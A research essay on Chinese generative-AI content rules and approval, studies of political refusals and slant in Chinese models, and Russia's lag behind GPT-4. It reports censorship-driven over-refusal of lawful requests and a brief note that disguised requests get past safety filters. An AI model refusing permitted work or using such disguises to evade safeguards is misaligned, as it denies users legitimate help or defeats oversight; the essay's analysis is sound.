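The Interim Measures gave companies no way to work out whether a chatbot was compliant enough. TC260, a government standards committee, supplied one in a draft standard in October 2023 (translated in CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)*, 2023) and released a later version, TC260-003, in February 2024 (translated in CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, 2024). The organisations that helped write TC260-003 included Baidu, Alibaba's cloud company, iFlytek and Zhipu AI, so some of the companies it applied to had a say in its numerical thresholds.

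The document lists 31 risks in five categories. For most of them, companies have to prepare keywords for filtering text and questions for testing the chatbot:

| Category | Risks | Keywords per risk | Test questions per risk | Questions to refuse per risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content against core socialist values | 8 | 200 | 50 | 20 |
| Discrimination | 9 | 100 | 50 | 20 |
| Commercial violations, such as copyright infringement | 5 | – | 20 | – |
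| Violations of other people's rights, such as privacy | 7 | – | 20 | – |
| Inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive services, such as medicine | 2 | – | 20 | – |
| Minimum for the whole list | 31 | 10,000 | 2,000 | 500 |

The keyword minimums gave priority to political content. Incitement to separatism needed twice as many keywords as sex discrimination, and invasion of privacy needed none. Most of these minimums were compulsory in October but became recommendations in February, so a company that prepared too few keywords could still report that it fully met the requirements. The pass marks for the tests stayed compulsory.

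TC260-003 has one sentence about the kinds of danger that worry many AI safety researchers. It advises companies to be careful with AI that might deceive people, copy itself or help someone make biological or chemical weapons, but it sets no test for any of these.

Four of the rules on training data and base models could affect how a company builds its model:

- A company must sample each source of text before collecting from it and check it again afterwards. If more than 5% of the material is "illegal and unhealthy", it can't use that source. The October draft would also have made companies keep a blacklist of such sources.
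- It may not train on information that China blocks under its cybersecurity rules. Read strictly, this could exclude a great deal of foreign text.
- It needs several sources for each language, and must balance any foreign material with domestic material.
- If it builds its service on another organisation's model, that organisation must have filed the model with the regulator.

Some readers thought the last rule banned the use of foreign models such as Meta's Llama. Some Chinese lawyers believed a company could still get approval if it fine-tuned such a model enough and showed that the result complied, according to Bit Wise's explainer *China's GenAI Content Security Standard* in the newsletter ChinaTalk.

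### How a chatbot would pass

Suppose a company in Chengdu wants to launch a chatbot called Magpie in the summer of 2024. It samples three sources of text and finds that forbidden material makes up 1% of the sample from an encyclopedia, 4% from a news archive and 7% from a discussion forum. It has to leave out the forum. It may use the other two, but it must filter out the forbidden items it finds in them.

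The company then draws 4,000 items at random from the filtered data, and its staff find problems in 120, for a pass rate of 97%, just above the 96% minimum. The company must also run automated checks on at least a tenth of all its data, and at least 98% of the data checked must pass. If Magpie had as much training data as Alibaba's Qwen-72B, it would have to check about 300 billion tokens.

After training the model, the company tests its answers. It writes 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks, draws 1,000 of them and has staff read Magpie's replies. At least 900 replies, or 90%, must contain none of the risks. Magpie must also reach 90% when the company checks replies by keyword and when it uses a classifier, a program trained to recognise forbidden content. A chatbot can therefore count as controllable even if one reply in ten breaks the rules, as long as this happens only on questions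 meant to provoke it.

The refusal test is stricter. The company draws 300 questions that Magpie should refuse and 300 that it should answer. Magpie has to refuse at least 95% of the first group and no more than 5% of the second. It might take three attempts:

| Version of Magpie | Forbidden questions refused (at least 285) | Permitted questions refused (at most 15) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 294 | 36 | Fails |
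| Relaxed | 276 | 9 | Fails |
| Retrained | 288 | 12 | Passes |

Magpie can't avoid politics and still pass, because the permitted questions must cover China's political system, ethnic groups, history and revolutionary heroes. Many forbidden questions are about the same subjects, so a filter that blocked every mention of Tibet would block questions about its mountains as well as requests for separatist slogans.

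Adjusting the filter's strictness reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other. Suppose the filter gives each question a risk score, and the scores for forbidden and permitted questions form two bell curves of equal width. A single cut-off can satisfy both limits only if their averages are at least 3.3 standard deviations apart. If they are closer, the company has to make the filter or the model better at telling the two kinds of question apart.

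An obvious weakness of the test is that the company writes the questions and marks the answers, so it could fill its question bank with easy cases. Bit Wise also points out that the test doesn't require anyone to try to trick the chatbot, for example by asking for forbidden claims under the pretext of studying foreign misinformation.

Three responsible people, including the company's legal representative, then have to sign the results, although one person may fill two of these roles. According to Bit Wise's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, the company would usually complete the ordinary algorithm registration first, which is largely a formality. For a public chatbot, it then goes through a separate and much harder filing for large models. It submits its self-assessment, user agreement, keyword list, test questions and data-labelling rules. It also gives the CAC's provincial office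 accounts to test Magpie. If officials dislike the answers, the company fine-tunes the model and they test it again, sometimes several times.

After the launch, the company has to screen what users type and suspend service to anyone who enters forbidden material three times in a row or five times in a day. It should update its keywords every week and its test questions every month, since what is sensitive can change quickly. If Magpie produces something illegal, Article 14 of the Interim Measures requires the company to stop it, correct the model and report the incident. The company also has to reassess the model after an important update.

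### Registration or licence

Scholars disagree about whether filing is registration or licensing. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang cites lawyers who observed that many companies only have to register their security assessments with local CAC offices. Sheehan believes that officials turned registration into something closer to a licence by not accepting it until a model satisfied them.

The wording of the rules supports Zhang, because Article 17 of the Interim Measures refers back to the 2021 rules, under which companies file after launch. But Bit Wise, a pseudonymous writer, interviewed several Chinese lawyers who had guided companies through the process, and their accounts support Sheehan. The lawyers contradicted each other on some details, such as whether provincial offices run their own tests or just forward the papers to Beijing, and said the procedure kept changing. Still, officials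 clearly get access to public chatbots before launch and can keep them offline. *Artificial Intelligence*, a timeline from MERICS, a German research institute on China, also calls this "a de-facto licensing regime".

For public chatbots, "licence" is the better description, because a company can't launch until its model is accepted. A rejected company can always adjust its model and apply again. The CAC had accepted 190 models by August 2024, but it doesn't publish rejections, so outsiders can't calculate how many applicants were held up.

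The first companies won approval in August 2023, before TC260 had published even a draft of its test. They worked from the Interim Measures, older censorship rules and whatever officials told them privately. Later applicants could see more clearly from TC260-003 what to prepare, although passing its tests did not guarantee approval.

### The national standard and actual practice

A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, has been in force since 1 November 2025. CSET's translation, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), shows that it keeps the 31 risks, the 5% limit for each data source and the 90% pass rate for answers. The other pass marks and the question banks are now in an appendix of reference methods. The main text no longer includes the ban on training with blocked information or the rule that companies use only base models that have been filed. Companies can now decide how many forbidden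 messages a user may send before service is suspended.

New requirements include that companies look for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. Models that run on a user's device also need a built-in safety filter, with keywords that update whenever the device connects to a network. DeepSeek, 01.AI and MiniMax helped write the national standard. None of the three was named among the drafters of TC260-003, though MiniMax's parent company may have taken part under another name.

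Chinese law classes this as a recommended standard, so it isn't legally binding. But officials can make it binding in practice by asking for it when a company files, and they may ask for more. The technology company NetEase says provincial CAC offices often demand higher scores than the published ones. It advises developers to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 test questions instead of 2,000, and to show that their model refuses at least 97% of forbidden questions instead of 95%. NetEase sells help with compliance, so it has an interest in making the process sound demanding, but its advice is consistent with what the lawyers told Bit Wise about repeated rounds of testing.

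The rules on training data are probably looser in practice than on paper. Several lawyers told Bit Wise that officials struggle to enforce the requirements to trace sources and respect copyright. An anonymous technology worker in Beijing argued that companies could train on forbidden data and conceal it. CSET (2025) also doubts how far companies will follow the standards while rushing to release new models. These accounts don't show how common evasion is, but it is plausible that rules on training data are harder to enforce than rules on chatbot answers. An official with a test account can check a chatbot's answers about Tiananmen Square in an afternoon, but would struggle to inspect trillions of tokens of training data.

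Alibaba asked for roughly this arrangement in April 2024. Apart from protecting national security, personal information and trade secrets, it wanted officials to avoid excessive control of training data and rely more on restricting what models produce. If officials enforce the rules this way, a developer can meet most of them through fine-tuning and filters, after the most expensive part of training is over.

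## Whether the content rules slowed Chinese developers or changed their priorities

China's content rules kept some chatbots from the public for months and made them evasive about Chinese politics, but probably did little to delay the first Chinese model as good as GPT-4. In 2023, many observers expected the rules to do more harm, because they thought censorship would deprive the models of information or force companies to severely limit them. Others expected little effect, or thought companies would turn to products the censors cared less about.

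### What people predicted in 2023

Stephen Roach, a Yale faculty member and former chairman of Morgan Stanley Asia, thought censorship would slow Chinese developers. In *How censorship in China could hold back its quest for AI supremacy*, published in the South China Morning Post in May 2023, he argued that language models depend on information, so a country that suppresses information will build weaker models. He cited the 2022 scores of Freedom House, an American organisation that rates internet freedom, which gave China 2 points out of 35 for limits on content, while the average country got 20. Roach also expected the new rules to do more damage than the old keyword filters, because regulators would have to keep up with a chatbot's constantly changing output, and the harder they tried, the less the chatbot would be able to produce. He conceded that nobody could measure the effect of censorship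 precisely.

Toner, Xiao and Ding also expected the rules to slow Chinese developers, but for a different reason. They argued in *Foreign Affairs* that developers understood their own models too poorly to remove one subject without damaging harmless answers as well. All developers had to trade usefulness against safety, they argued, but Chinese companies would choose caution because the penalties for a mistake were so severe. One Chinese chief executive joked to Xiao that China's models could not even count to ten, because they would have to say eight and nine, which together suggest 1989, the year of the Tiananmen Square protests.

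CNAS's *China's Censors Are Afraid of What Chatbots Might Say* (March 2023) warned that the party's priorities might "dramatically hinder" the development and release of language models. *A Red Flag?* (2023), by the legal scholars Abiri and Huang, went further, saying that the Interim Measures would slow generative AI in China and that the regulators may well have wanted this.

Other observers expected the rules to hinder developers only slightly. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *From ChatGPT to ChatCCP* predicted that Chinese companies would build their own chatbots under party supervision. In September 2023 The China Project's *This is the state of generative AI in China*, drawing on months of discussions with the main companies, reported that they were pressing ahead and showed little concern about domestic regulation. The companies had some reason for confidence, since the CAC had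 relaxed its draft rules after hearing from them and then approved about a dozen public services within weeks. However, they had good reason not to criticise their regulator to outsiders.

Regulators relaxed the draft Measures before they took effect, which is evidence against a deliberate slowdown. Zou and Zhang (2025), in *Navigating China's regulatory approach to generative artificial intelligence and large language models*, note that the final Measures exempted research and put much more emphasis on development than the draft had. They quote Wang Liming, a prominent Chinese law professor, who considered falling behind technologically the greatest danger China faced. Abiri and Huang's reading fits the April draft better than the final Measures.

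The China Project also described a third possibility, that the rules would redirect companies more than slow them. It expected developers to concentrate on tools for particular industries, which raise fewer content problems because the public does not use them. Companies would presumably also put more work into controlling their models' output. All three predictions could be partly right, since a rule might delay one product, encourage another and have no effect on research.

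### Training data

Roach's evidence concerned what people in China are allowed to read, but developers can collect text from anywhere. Alibaba trained Tongyi Qianwen on Chinese and English, according to The China Project, and BAAI's Aquila, an open model from June 2023, also worked in both languages. Censors have little reason to object to most of the vast amount of mathematics, science and computer code available in English.

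Test results also suggest that censorship did not leave Chinese models seriously short of information. If censored Chinese text had badly weakened them, they should have done worst in Chinese. But in the University of Hong Kong's comparison, Ernie-Bot 4 beat GPT-4 in Chinese and trailed it on college-level questions in English. In February 2024, GPT-4 ranked first on the SuperCLUE benchmark of Chinese ability, with Ernie close behind (Table.Media, 2024). Chinese developers probably used more Chinese text than OpenAI did, which could hide some of the harm from censorship, but severe harm should still have lowered the Chinese scores noticeably.

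Censorship does leave gaps in what models can learn. Pan and Xu (2026) point out in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* that decades of deletions have removed much of the material about events such as protests from the Chinese internet. But foreign developers who train on Chinese text inherit the same gaps. Osmonbekov (2026) reported in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate* that GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave answers friendlier to Beijing in Chinese than in English. Roach himself cited a finding that GPT-3.5 produced far more false information in Chinese than in English. Since GPT-3.5 is American, this suggests that models are generally weaker in Chinese, not that Chinese companies have a special handicap.

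The rules on training data could have hurt developers more, and officials have made some effort to enforce them. Pan and Xu quote the CAC's account of a 2025 campaign in which the start-up Baichuan stopped using questionable sources and adopted strict standards for collecting web pages. Measuring the effect of such a change would be expensive, because someone would have to train the same large model twice, with and without the forbidden sources.

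### Refusals and distorted answers

The evidence about what the models refuse to discuss is much better. Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models, some from 2023 and some from 2025. They took the questions from Human Rights Watch reports, Wikipedia pages that China had blocked individually, and events that censors had removed from social media. They asked each question in 100 separate conversations.

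When Pan and Xu asked in Chinese, Baichuan's model refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek's 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and Zhipu's ChatGLM 10%. The five American models refused 0% to 2.8% of the time. One Chinese model also falsely described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist who had contributed to nuclear weapons technology. About 22% of DeepSeek's responses were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models, although the rates for Baichuan and ChatGLM were no higher than the American ones.

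Pan and Xu checked whether Chinese training data or weaker technology could explain these refusals. All the models they compared refused more often in Chinese than in English, as one would expect if the data mattered, but the gap between Chinese and foreign models was much larger. On 30 less sensitive topics, the Chinese models refused far less often. These results make deliberate restriction the most likely main cause.

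The version of ChatGLM in the study came out before the 2023 rules took effect and refused much less often than the other Chinese models, which suggests that the rules contributed to the refusals. But ChatGLM also had academic origins, which might explain the difference, and Pan and Xu do not claim to have shown that regulation caused the refusals. Some refusals may not be censorship. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025), a study of questions about political figures, counted some answers as refusals because the model responded that it had no information about the person.

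Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, used a more precise design. They wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity and produced three versions of each, changing only the names of the cities and the word for the government. They then compared four Chinese models with four American ones:

| Where the request was set | Refusals by Chinese models | Refusals by American models |
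|---|---|---|
| China | 86.1% | 22.9% |
| A foreign democracy | 24.0% | 0.0% |
| An invented place | 28.5% | 0.3% |

Moonshot's Kimi gave a detailed plan for organising a petition in a Canadian city. When researchers substituted Chinese cities, it referred them to official channels instead.

The Chinese models also refused 60% of requests that involved mobilising other people, compared with 33% of those that only expressed a view. Even when the aim was to organise support for the government, they refused 54% of requests. This resembles the priorities of China's censors, who have long worried more about collective action than about complaints.

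The American models also refused much more often when a request concerned China, even though their developers do not have to satisfy the CAC. Chinese regulation therefore can't account for the whole pattern, and Liu and colleagues do not claim that it caused the Chinese models' behaviour.

Another part of the study tests Toner, Xiao and Ding's claim that restrictions are blunt. In the English version, the Chinese models refused 42% of requests that criticised a government without trying to organise anyone. Liu and colleagues then asked the same models, in Chinese, to classify such requests instead of carrying them out. Three of the four did so without refusing, and they recognised 95% of this criticism as involving no mobilisation. These models could tell criticism from mobilisation, but their restrictions didn't make full use of that ability. This fits the argument about cautious companies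 better than the one about crude tools, at least for models of 2026. Liu and colleagues also think the excess refusals could be a side effect of other safety training or come from the training data.

Counting only refusals understates the restrictions in Chinese, where 23% of the models' answers to political requests were evasive, for instance recommending official channels, compared with 2% in English.

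Models can also slant an answer without refusing. Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, had 19 models describe 3,991 politically important people and then judged how favourable each description was. They found ideological differences between Chinese, Russian, Arab and Western models, and also among the American ones. Such slant is a defect in a source of information, but it is weak evidence about whether a model can write software.

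Some restrictions affect ordinary use. DeepSeek refused to give Pan and Xu travel advice about one section of the Great Wall, possibly because nearby inscriptions praise Mao Zedong. But a company that wants help with its accounts will rarely encounter the restrictions these researchers measured.

### Whether safety training makes models less able

Political restrictions could still do wider harm if training a model to refuse also made it worse at reasoning. Researchers at China Unicom, a state-owned telecommunications company, tested this in *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025). They used about 50,000 examples to fine-tune DeepSeek-R1 and six smaller models that had learned from its answers. Their safety benchmark has 31 categories in five areas, the same structure as China's TC260-003 standard, so the experiment is close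 to what a company would do to prepare for approval.

The training had a strong effect on political content. R1's accuracy at identifying incitement to separatism rose by 72 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues then repeated three tests of general ability:

| Test | Largest loss | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH-500) | 3.1 points | 1.1 points |
| Science (GPQA) | 1.8 points | 5.0 points |
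| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 4.1 points | None |

Programming scores declined most consistently, by 0.3 to 4.1 points. Those losses are small compared with the 19-point gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in programming, though that gap was measured on a different test. Some mathematics and science scores rose and others fell, so some of those changes are probably due to chance.

Huawei reported an even smaller loss of performance, under 1%, for DeepSeek-R1-Safe, a version of R1 that it developed with Zhejiang University. Eduardo Baptista reported for Reuters in September 2025 that Huawei said the model blocked almost all politically sensitive and other harmful content, but was far less successful when users disguised their requests.

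Both organisations had an interest in reporting that safety training did little harm to their models' abilities. The China Unicom team also mixed examples of step-by-step reasoning into its training data to protect those abilities, and companies working in a hurry in 2023 may have been less careful. Neither project measured the effect of removing text before the main training. But the results of both suggest that a capable model can learn to obey the content rules without losing much of its ability in other areas.

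Companies can also block answers without retraining the model. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025), an audit of DeepSeek-R1 with 646 sensitive topics, reports that DeepSeek's API sometimes returned an error message instead of an answer. A separate filter presumably blocked these answers, which would leave the model's abilities unchanged.

### The wait before public launch

The clearest effect of the content rules was delay. On 3 February 2023 the Chinese company Yuan Yu launched ChatYuan, a chatbot it hoped would compete with ChatGPT. Asked about the economy, ChatYuan listed a housing bubble, weak investment and pollution, and said the outlook was not optimistic. It also named Russia as the aggressor in Ukraine, according to the Georgetown Security Studies Review. Global Voices' *Will Chinese advanced AI chatbots survive China’s online censorship?* (2023) reports that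 the company suspended the service on 9 February, citing a breach of existing regulations, and later described the interruption as maintenance. Taiwan News reports that ChatYuan lasted only three days, but six is more likely because Global Voices gives the date of the suspension notice.

ChatYuan already had a keyword filter, which rejected a question about Xi Jinping for containing forbidden terms. Such a filter is little use when a harmless question about the economy produces an unwelcome answer. ChatYuan's closure showed larger companies that they would need to control what their models wrote as well as what users typed.

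Later that month, regulators told Alibaba and Tencent not to offer access to ChatGPT and said companies should notify officials before launching similar products. Caixin's *China’s AI Stock Frenzy Cools Amid Reported Chatbot Ban* (2023) described how a rally in Chinese AI shares weakened as reports of the ban spread.

Baidu presented Ernie Bot on 16 March but opened it only to invited testers. Baidu received approval on 30 August and opened it to everyone the next day. According to Free Malaysia Today's *Baidu AI bot gets Chinese regulatory OK* (2023), Baidu and Alibaba had held back their public chatbots until the government finished the rules and approved the products. Approval came 15 days after the Interim Measures took effect, so Baidu spent most of the five and a half months between launch and public release waiting for the rules to take effect.

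The rules alone probably delayed Ernie Bot's public launch by less than five and a half months. DigiTimes reports that Baidu upgraded the underlying model to version 3.5 before the launch. OpenAI had held GPT-4 back even longer without any such rules. Baidu might have opened Ernie Bot to the public in the spring if the rules had allowed it, but it might also have waited for the better version.

Approvals then came fairly quickly. China Daily lists eight companies and research institutes in the first group, including ByteDance, SenseTime and Zhipu AI. Ye's *China Approves Over 40 AI Models For Public Use in 6 Months* reports that the authorities had approved more than 40 models in four batches by late January 2024. Ye also cites a count of 130 Chinese language models by the brokerage CLSA. Regulators had not necessarily blocked the other 90, since many models were for research or business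 and needed no approval. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reports that the total had reached 748 services by the end of 2025. These counts show that developers could get approval, but not how long each applicant waited or how many gave up.

A late launch could slow development by depriving a company of feedback. Robin Li said that opening Ernie Bot to the public would bring in "massive" feedback and help Baidu improve it quickly, DW reported. By then OpenAI had been learning from ChatGPT's users for nine months. But Baidu could already learn from its invited testers and from users of its search engine and other products, which had Ernie built in. Such feedback, like OpenAI's fine-tuning of GPT-4, also does more to make a model's answers helpful than to add to its knowledge.

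The approval process also did not stop companies from publishing their models. 01.AI was among the companies approved in January 2024, but it had released Yi-34B as an open-weight model two months earlier.

On the extreme assumption that each month Ernie Bot waited for approval set back all Chinese model development by a month, China would have matched GPT-4 after about eight and a half months without the wait, instead of 14. The real effect must have been much smaller, because developers kept training models throughout. DeepSeek, which made the model that matched GPT-4, was not in the first group of companies approved.

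### The choice of products

Chinese companies put a lot of effort into selling AI to businesses in 2023. Alibaba mainly aimed to license Tongyi Qianwen to other organisations, and its early users included the phone maker OPPO and Zhejiang University, according to The China Project. Baidu offered models for transport and energy. Tencent used its Hunyuan model in about 50 of its own services and had not yet released a public chatbot. The China Project linked this focus on industry partly to the content rules.

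These companies also had commercial reasons for the same choice. Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei already rented computing power to businesses, so a customer who licensed one of their models could also rent their chips. In 2023 nobody was sure how to make money from a free public chatbot. OpenAI was also licensing its models to businesses, even though no American regulator was checking them for political content.

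Baidu opened Ernie Bot to the public the day after its approval in August 2023, and Alibaba obtained permission for a public version of Tongyi Qianwen in early September. By December Ernie Bot had more than 100 million users, Ye reports. The content rules still applied, which suggests that fear of them was not the main reason companies had preferred business customers. The rules had delayed these public products, but the companies still wanted to release them. Tencent's restraint is better evidence that the rules changed a company's priorities, though Tencent may simply have preferred to improve its existing services.

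Investors don't seem to have regarded the rules as decisive either. They were putting large sums into Chinese generative AI in 2023 even while companies waited for approval, according to Free Malaysia Today. Baidu's shares rose 3.2% in Hong Kong on the day Ernie Bot opened to the public. They had fallen twice as much on the day of the bot's disappointing presentation in March. Some investors had probably expected the approval, so the rise may understate its value to them.

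Some start-ups moved their operations abroad to sell to foreign customers. Toner, Xiao and Ding attributed this to Chinese regulation, the weak economy, easier access to foreign investment and a wish to avoid American restrictions. Buyl and colleagues later found that Chinese models aimed at the home market differed politically from those aimed at foreign users, which suggests that developers adapt a model's politics to its customers. Companies could do this and still sell in both markets.

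The rules created work that companies would not otherwise have done. Huawei used 1,000 Ascend chips to train DeepSeek-R1-Safe, about half as many chips as DeepSeek had used for V3, though Huawei's are weaker and the report on the model doesn't say how long it used them. China Unicom's project, with 50,000 training examples, was much smaller. In February 2023, a user of the social network Weibo joked that a Chinese company would need 5,000 censors to produce what OpenAI had made with a staff of 500. But companies seem to have automated much of this work, and its cost was modest compared with that of training a leading model.

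### The argument from later success

The simplest argument that the rules did little harm to Chinese AI is that China went on to build excellent models under them. DeepSeek-V2 matched GPT-4 nine months after the Interim Measures took effect, and Chinese models have stayed closer to American ones since. If Roach and CNAS meant that censorship would keep China from building strong models, their predictions look much too pessimistic.

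Nobody could observe how the same companies would have done without the rules. China might have matched GPT-4 in ten months if developers had been free to use any data and launch whenever they liked. The chip shortage makes the effect of the rules harder to isolate, because it could explain much of the lag by itself. Better engineering could also have made up for time lost to censorship, hiding the delay.

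Mistral, a French developer with limited resources, is a rough comparison for China's 01.AI. It did not have to follow Chinese content rules and could buy the best American chips. Its Mixtral 8x7B passed GPT-3.5 on Epoch AI's index in December 2023, a month after 01.AI's Yi-34B did. The two companies differed in many other ways, so one pair of models can't show how much the rules slowed Chinese developers. But if the rules had severely slowed model-building, 01.AI should have been well behind Mistral.

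The success of the leading developers can also hide losses among smaller ones. A large company can afford lawyers, test questions and several rounds of changes, while a small one may run out of money before it gets approval. Yuan Yu lost its public chatbot within a week, and start-ups that abandoned similar plans do not appear in the approval counts or the benchmarks. The rules could therefore have reduced the number and variety of Chinese chatbots without changing when the country's best laboratory matched GPT-4.

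## Russia: Sber, Yandex and the distance to GPT-4

Russia was further from GPT-4 than China was in 2023. Its two main developers, the state-controlled bank Sber and the search company Yandex, had chatbots that could at best compete with GPT-3.5 in Russian. Sber's own test results suggest it matched GPT-4 in about March 2025, two years after GPT-4's release and ten months after DeepSeek matched it. Russian chatbots avoid many political subjects, but a shortage of chips explains much more of the delay than censorship does.

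### What Russia had in 2022 and 2023

In June 2022 Yandex published YaLM 100B, an open-weight model with 100 billion parameters. No GPT-like model under a licence that allowed commercial use was larger, according to The Hindu's *Russia’s Yandex opens public access to AI large language model*. Yandex's own description, *YaLM 100B*, gives a training time of 65 days on 800 of Nvidia's A100 chips, with 1.7 terabytes of English and Russian text. Analytics India Magazine puts the training at 300 billion tokens, which gives an estimate of the compute:

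6 × (1 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^11) = 1.8 × 10^23 operations

Training YaLM took a little over half the computation OpenAI had used for GPT-3 two years earlier, and less than a hundredth of the estimate for GPT-4. At the same speed, the same 800 chips would have needed about 21 years to train a model with GPT-4's estimated computation. Better software would have shortened this a good deal, but not to a practical length.

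Yandex's rival to ChatGPT was YandexGPT rather than YaLM, which also generated text. Yandex had built YandexGPT into its voice assistant, Alice, by November 2023. The company has disclosed little about YandexGPT's design or training.

Sber announced its chatbot, GigaChat, on 24 April 2023. *Russia's Sberbank Launches Own Version of ChatGPT* (The Moscow Times, 2023) reports that testers had to sign up through a closed Telegram channel. The commentator Ben Dubow puts GigaChat's size at 18 billion parameters in *Putin Wants Russia to Win the Artificial Intelligence Race* (2023). By the end of the year Sber had a version with 29 billion. According to HSE University, a Sber vice-president told a conference that this version had beaten the average score of 56.4 in Russia's school-leaving exam in social studies, but Sber chose the subject and ran the test itself.

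### Optimists and sceptics

Sber's main claim for GigaChat was that it conversed more intelligently in Russian than foreign models did, according to Cyprus Mail's *Russia's Sberbank releases ChatGPT rival GigaChat* (2023). That December, the consulting firm Yakov & Partners made a similar claim for both Sber and Yandex in *Artificial Intelligence in Russia* (2023), which has a preface co-signed by a Yandex director. The report counts Russia among only about ten countries actively developing general-purpose generative models, and says Russian models were in high demand because they understood Russian better.

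The firm's own survey was less flattering. It covered technology chiefs at 100 of the largest Russian companies, and a fifth said they used generative AI. More than 90% of these used Russian models, though that figure includes Sber's image generator, Kandinsky. All of them used OpenAI's models, even though ChatGPT was closed to users in Russia, so they evidently didn't regard Russian models as a full substitute. Tech Wire Asia's *Russia’s biggest bank unveils GigaChat, another rival to ChatGPT* reports that ChatGPT blocked users in Russia, while Dubow writes that Russia banned ChatGPT.

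President Vladimir Putin said in 2017 that whoever led in AI would rule the world. On 24 November 2023 he told a Moscow conference that some Western models were "biased" and ignored Russian culture, and that their monopoly in Russia was "unacceptable, dangerous and inadmissible". The Moscow Times' *Putin Says Russia Must Rival 'Dangerous' Western AI* (2023) reported his conclusion that Russia had to compete with its own technology. His remarks are little evidence of how good Russia's models were.

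Ten days before the speech, Dubow wrote that Russia was "hopelessly behind". He cited the loss of chips, engineers and capital after the invasion of Ukraine, the small amount of Russian text online, and censorship. He also compared GigaChat's 18 billion parameters with an estimated 1.76 trillion for GPT-4. That comparison is weak, because the GPT-4 figure is unconfirmed and Yi-34B passed GPT-3.5 that month with 34 billion parameters.

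After DeepSeek became famous in early 2025, The Bell, an independent news outlet, interviewed Russian developers as well as experts. All of them said Russia kept lagging behind, according to Mironenko's *How Russia is losing the AI race*. Valery Babushkin, who has written a book on designing machine-learning systems, put the gap at "about a generation and a half" and expected it to grow.

### How the models did in Russian

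Sber's claim about conversation had some support at first. Dubow (2024), in *Embarrassingly for the Kremlin, Russian AI Isn’t Good Enough for Its Own*, reports that Russian technology bloggers overwhelmingly preferred ChatGPT in 2023, but that GigaChat seemed to do better in longer Russian conversations. Dubow also reports that Sber released a new GigaChat early in 2024 that performed about as well as GPT-3.5 on a set of Russian-language questions, a result taken from Sber's own blog. If this is right, Sber took a little over a year to match GPT-3.5, and did so only in Russian.

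By June 2024 foreign models had moved well ahead in Russian too. In the Russian rankings of the voting site Arena, a model from China's 01.AI came sixth and one from Zhipu AI came 16th, both ahead of GPT-3.5. Dubow infers that they were also ahead of GigaChat. The inference is plausible but indirect, since it combines one company's test with a public vote on different questions. He also notes that Russian disinformation operators, who needed good Russian text, had used OpenAI's models.

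The main Russian benchmark is MERA, which dates from January 2024. Fenogenova, Chervyakov and colleagues (2024), in *MERA*, found that the models they tested, which included Meta's Llama 2 and several Russian ones, were far below human level. Sber's developers later reported MERA scores for their own models and foreign ones in a paper by the GigaChat team (2025), *GigaChat Family*:

| Model | Origin | MERA score |
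|---|---|---|
| Human baseline | – | 0.852 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | United States | 0.682 |
| DeepSeek V3 | China | 0.677 |
| GigaChat 2 MAX | Russia | 0.670 |
| GPT-4o | United States | 0.642 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | China | 0.601 |
| T-lite | Russia, adapted from a foreign model | 0.552 |
| GigaChat 2 | Russia | 0.541 |
| ruGPT-3.5 | Russia (unrelated to OpenAI's GPT-3.5) | 0.213 |

GigaChat 2 MAX, from March 2025, beat GPT-4o, a later and stronger model than the original GPT-4. Its largest leads were 23 points on arithmetic with altered rules and 12 points on questions from the Russian school-leaving exam. It scored one point lower than GPT-4o on MaMuRAMu, a test of knowledge and reasoning across many subjects.

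The English results are more directly comparable with GPT-4's. GigaChat 2 MAX scored 86.0% on MMLU, against 86.4% for GPT-4 in March 2023, and 87.1% on the short programming tasks, against GPT-4's 67.0%. An earlier version, GigaChat MAX, had scored only about 80% on MMLU in November 2024. March 2025 is therefore the earliest date with good evidence of a GPT-4-level Russian model.

This date is uncertain. The scores come from Sber, and *MERA*'s lead author, Alena Fenogenova, also supervised research for the GigaChat paper. Sber keeps the training data of its best models secret, so outsiders can't check whether test questions leaked into it. But Yandex might have matched GPT-4 earlier without publishing enough to show it.

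A model's rank on MERA can also change quickly. MERA's *GigaChat 2 Pro* (2025) once ranked that smaller model ninth, with a score of 0.649. A later version of the page gives the same score but ranks the model 38th.

### Why Russia was behind

Limited access to chips is the most important cause of the gap. Nvidia stopped selling to Russia after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Unlike Chinese developers in 2023, Russian developers could neither buy Nvidia's slower chips nor rent better ones from American cloud providers. They turned to parallel imports, goods brought in through other countries without the maker's consent. The Bell reports that the advanced chips cost $30,000 to $40,000 each, that the extra logistics made them even more expensive in Russia, and that nobody had stockpiled them.

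At those prices, a cluster the size of the one DeepSeek used for V3 would have cost $60 million to $80 million before the mark-up. Russia's biggest bank could probably have found the money. It would have been harder to buy thousands of identical chips, and the equipment to connect them, through intermediaries. A cluster of 10,000 chips would have cost $300 million to $400 million, more than a quarter of the 66 billion roubles ($1.02 billion) that the government allocated to its national AI strategy in 2019.

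Russia was already behind when it could buy chips freely, so sanctions explain only part of the gap. Yandex presumably acquired its A100s before the invasion, yet YaLM used much less compute than GPT-3. Dubow writes that the national strategy had concentrated on defence, manufacturing and farming. Developers told The Bell that Russian companies began to explore language models seriously only after ChatGPT's success. Yandex had started earlier, with YaLM, but was less willing to spend than OpenAI.

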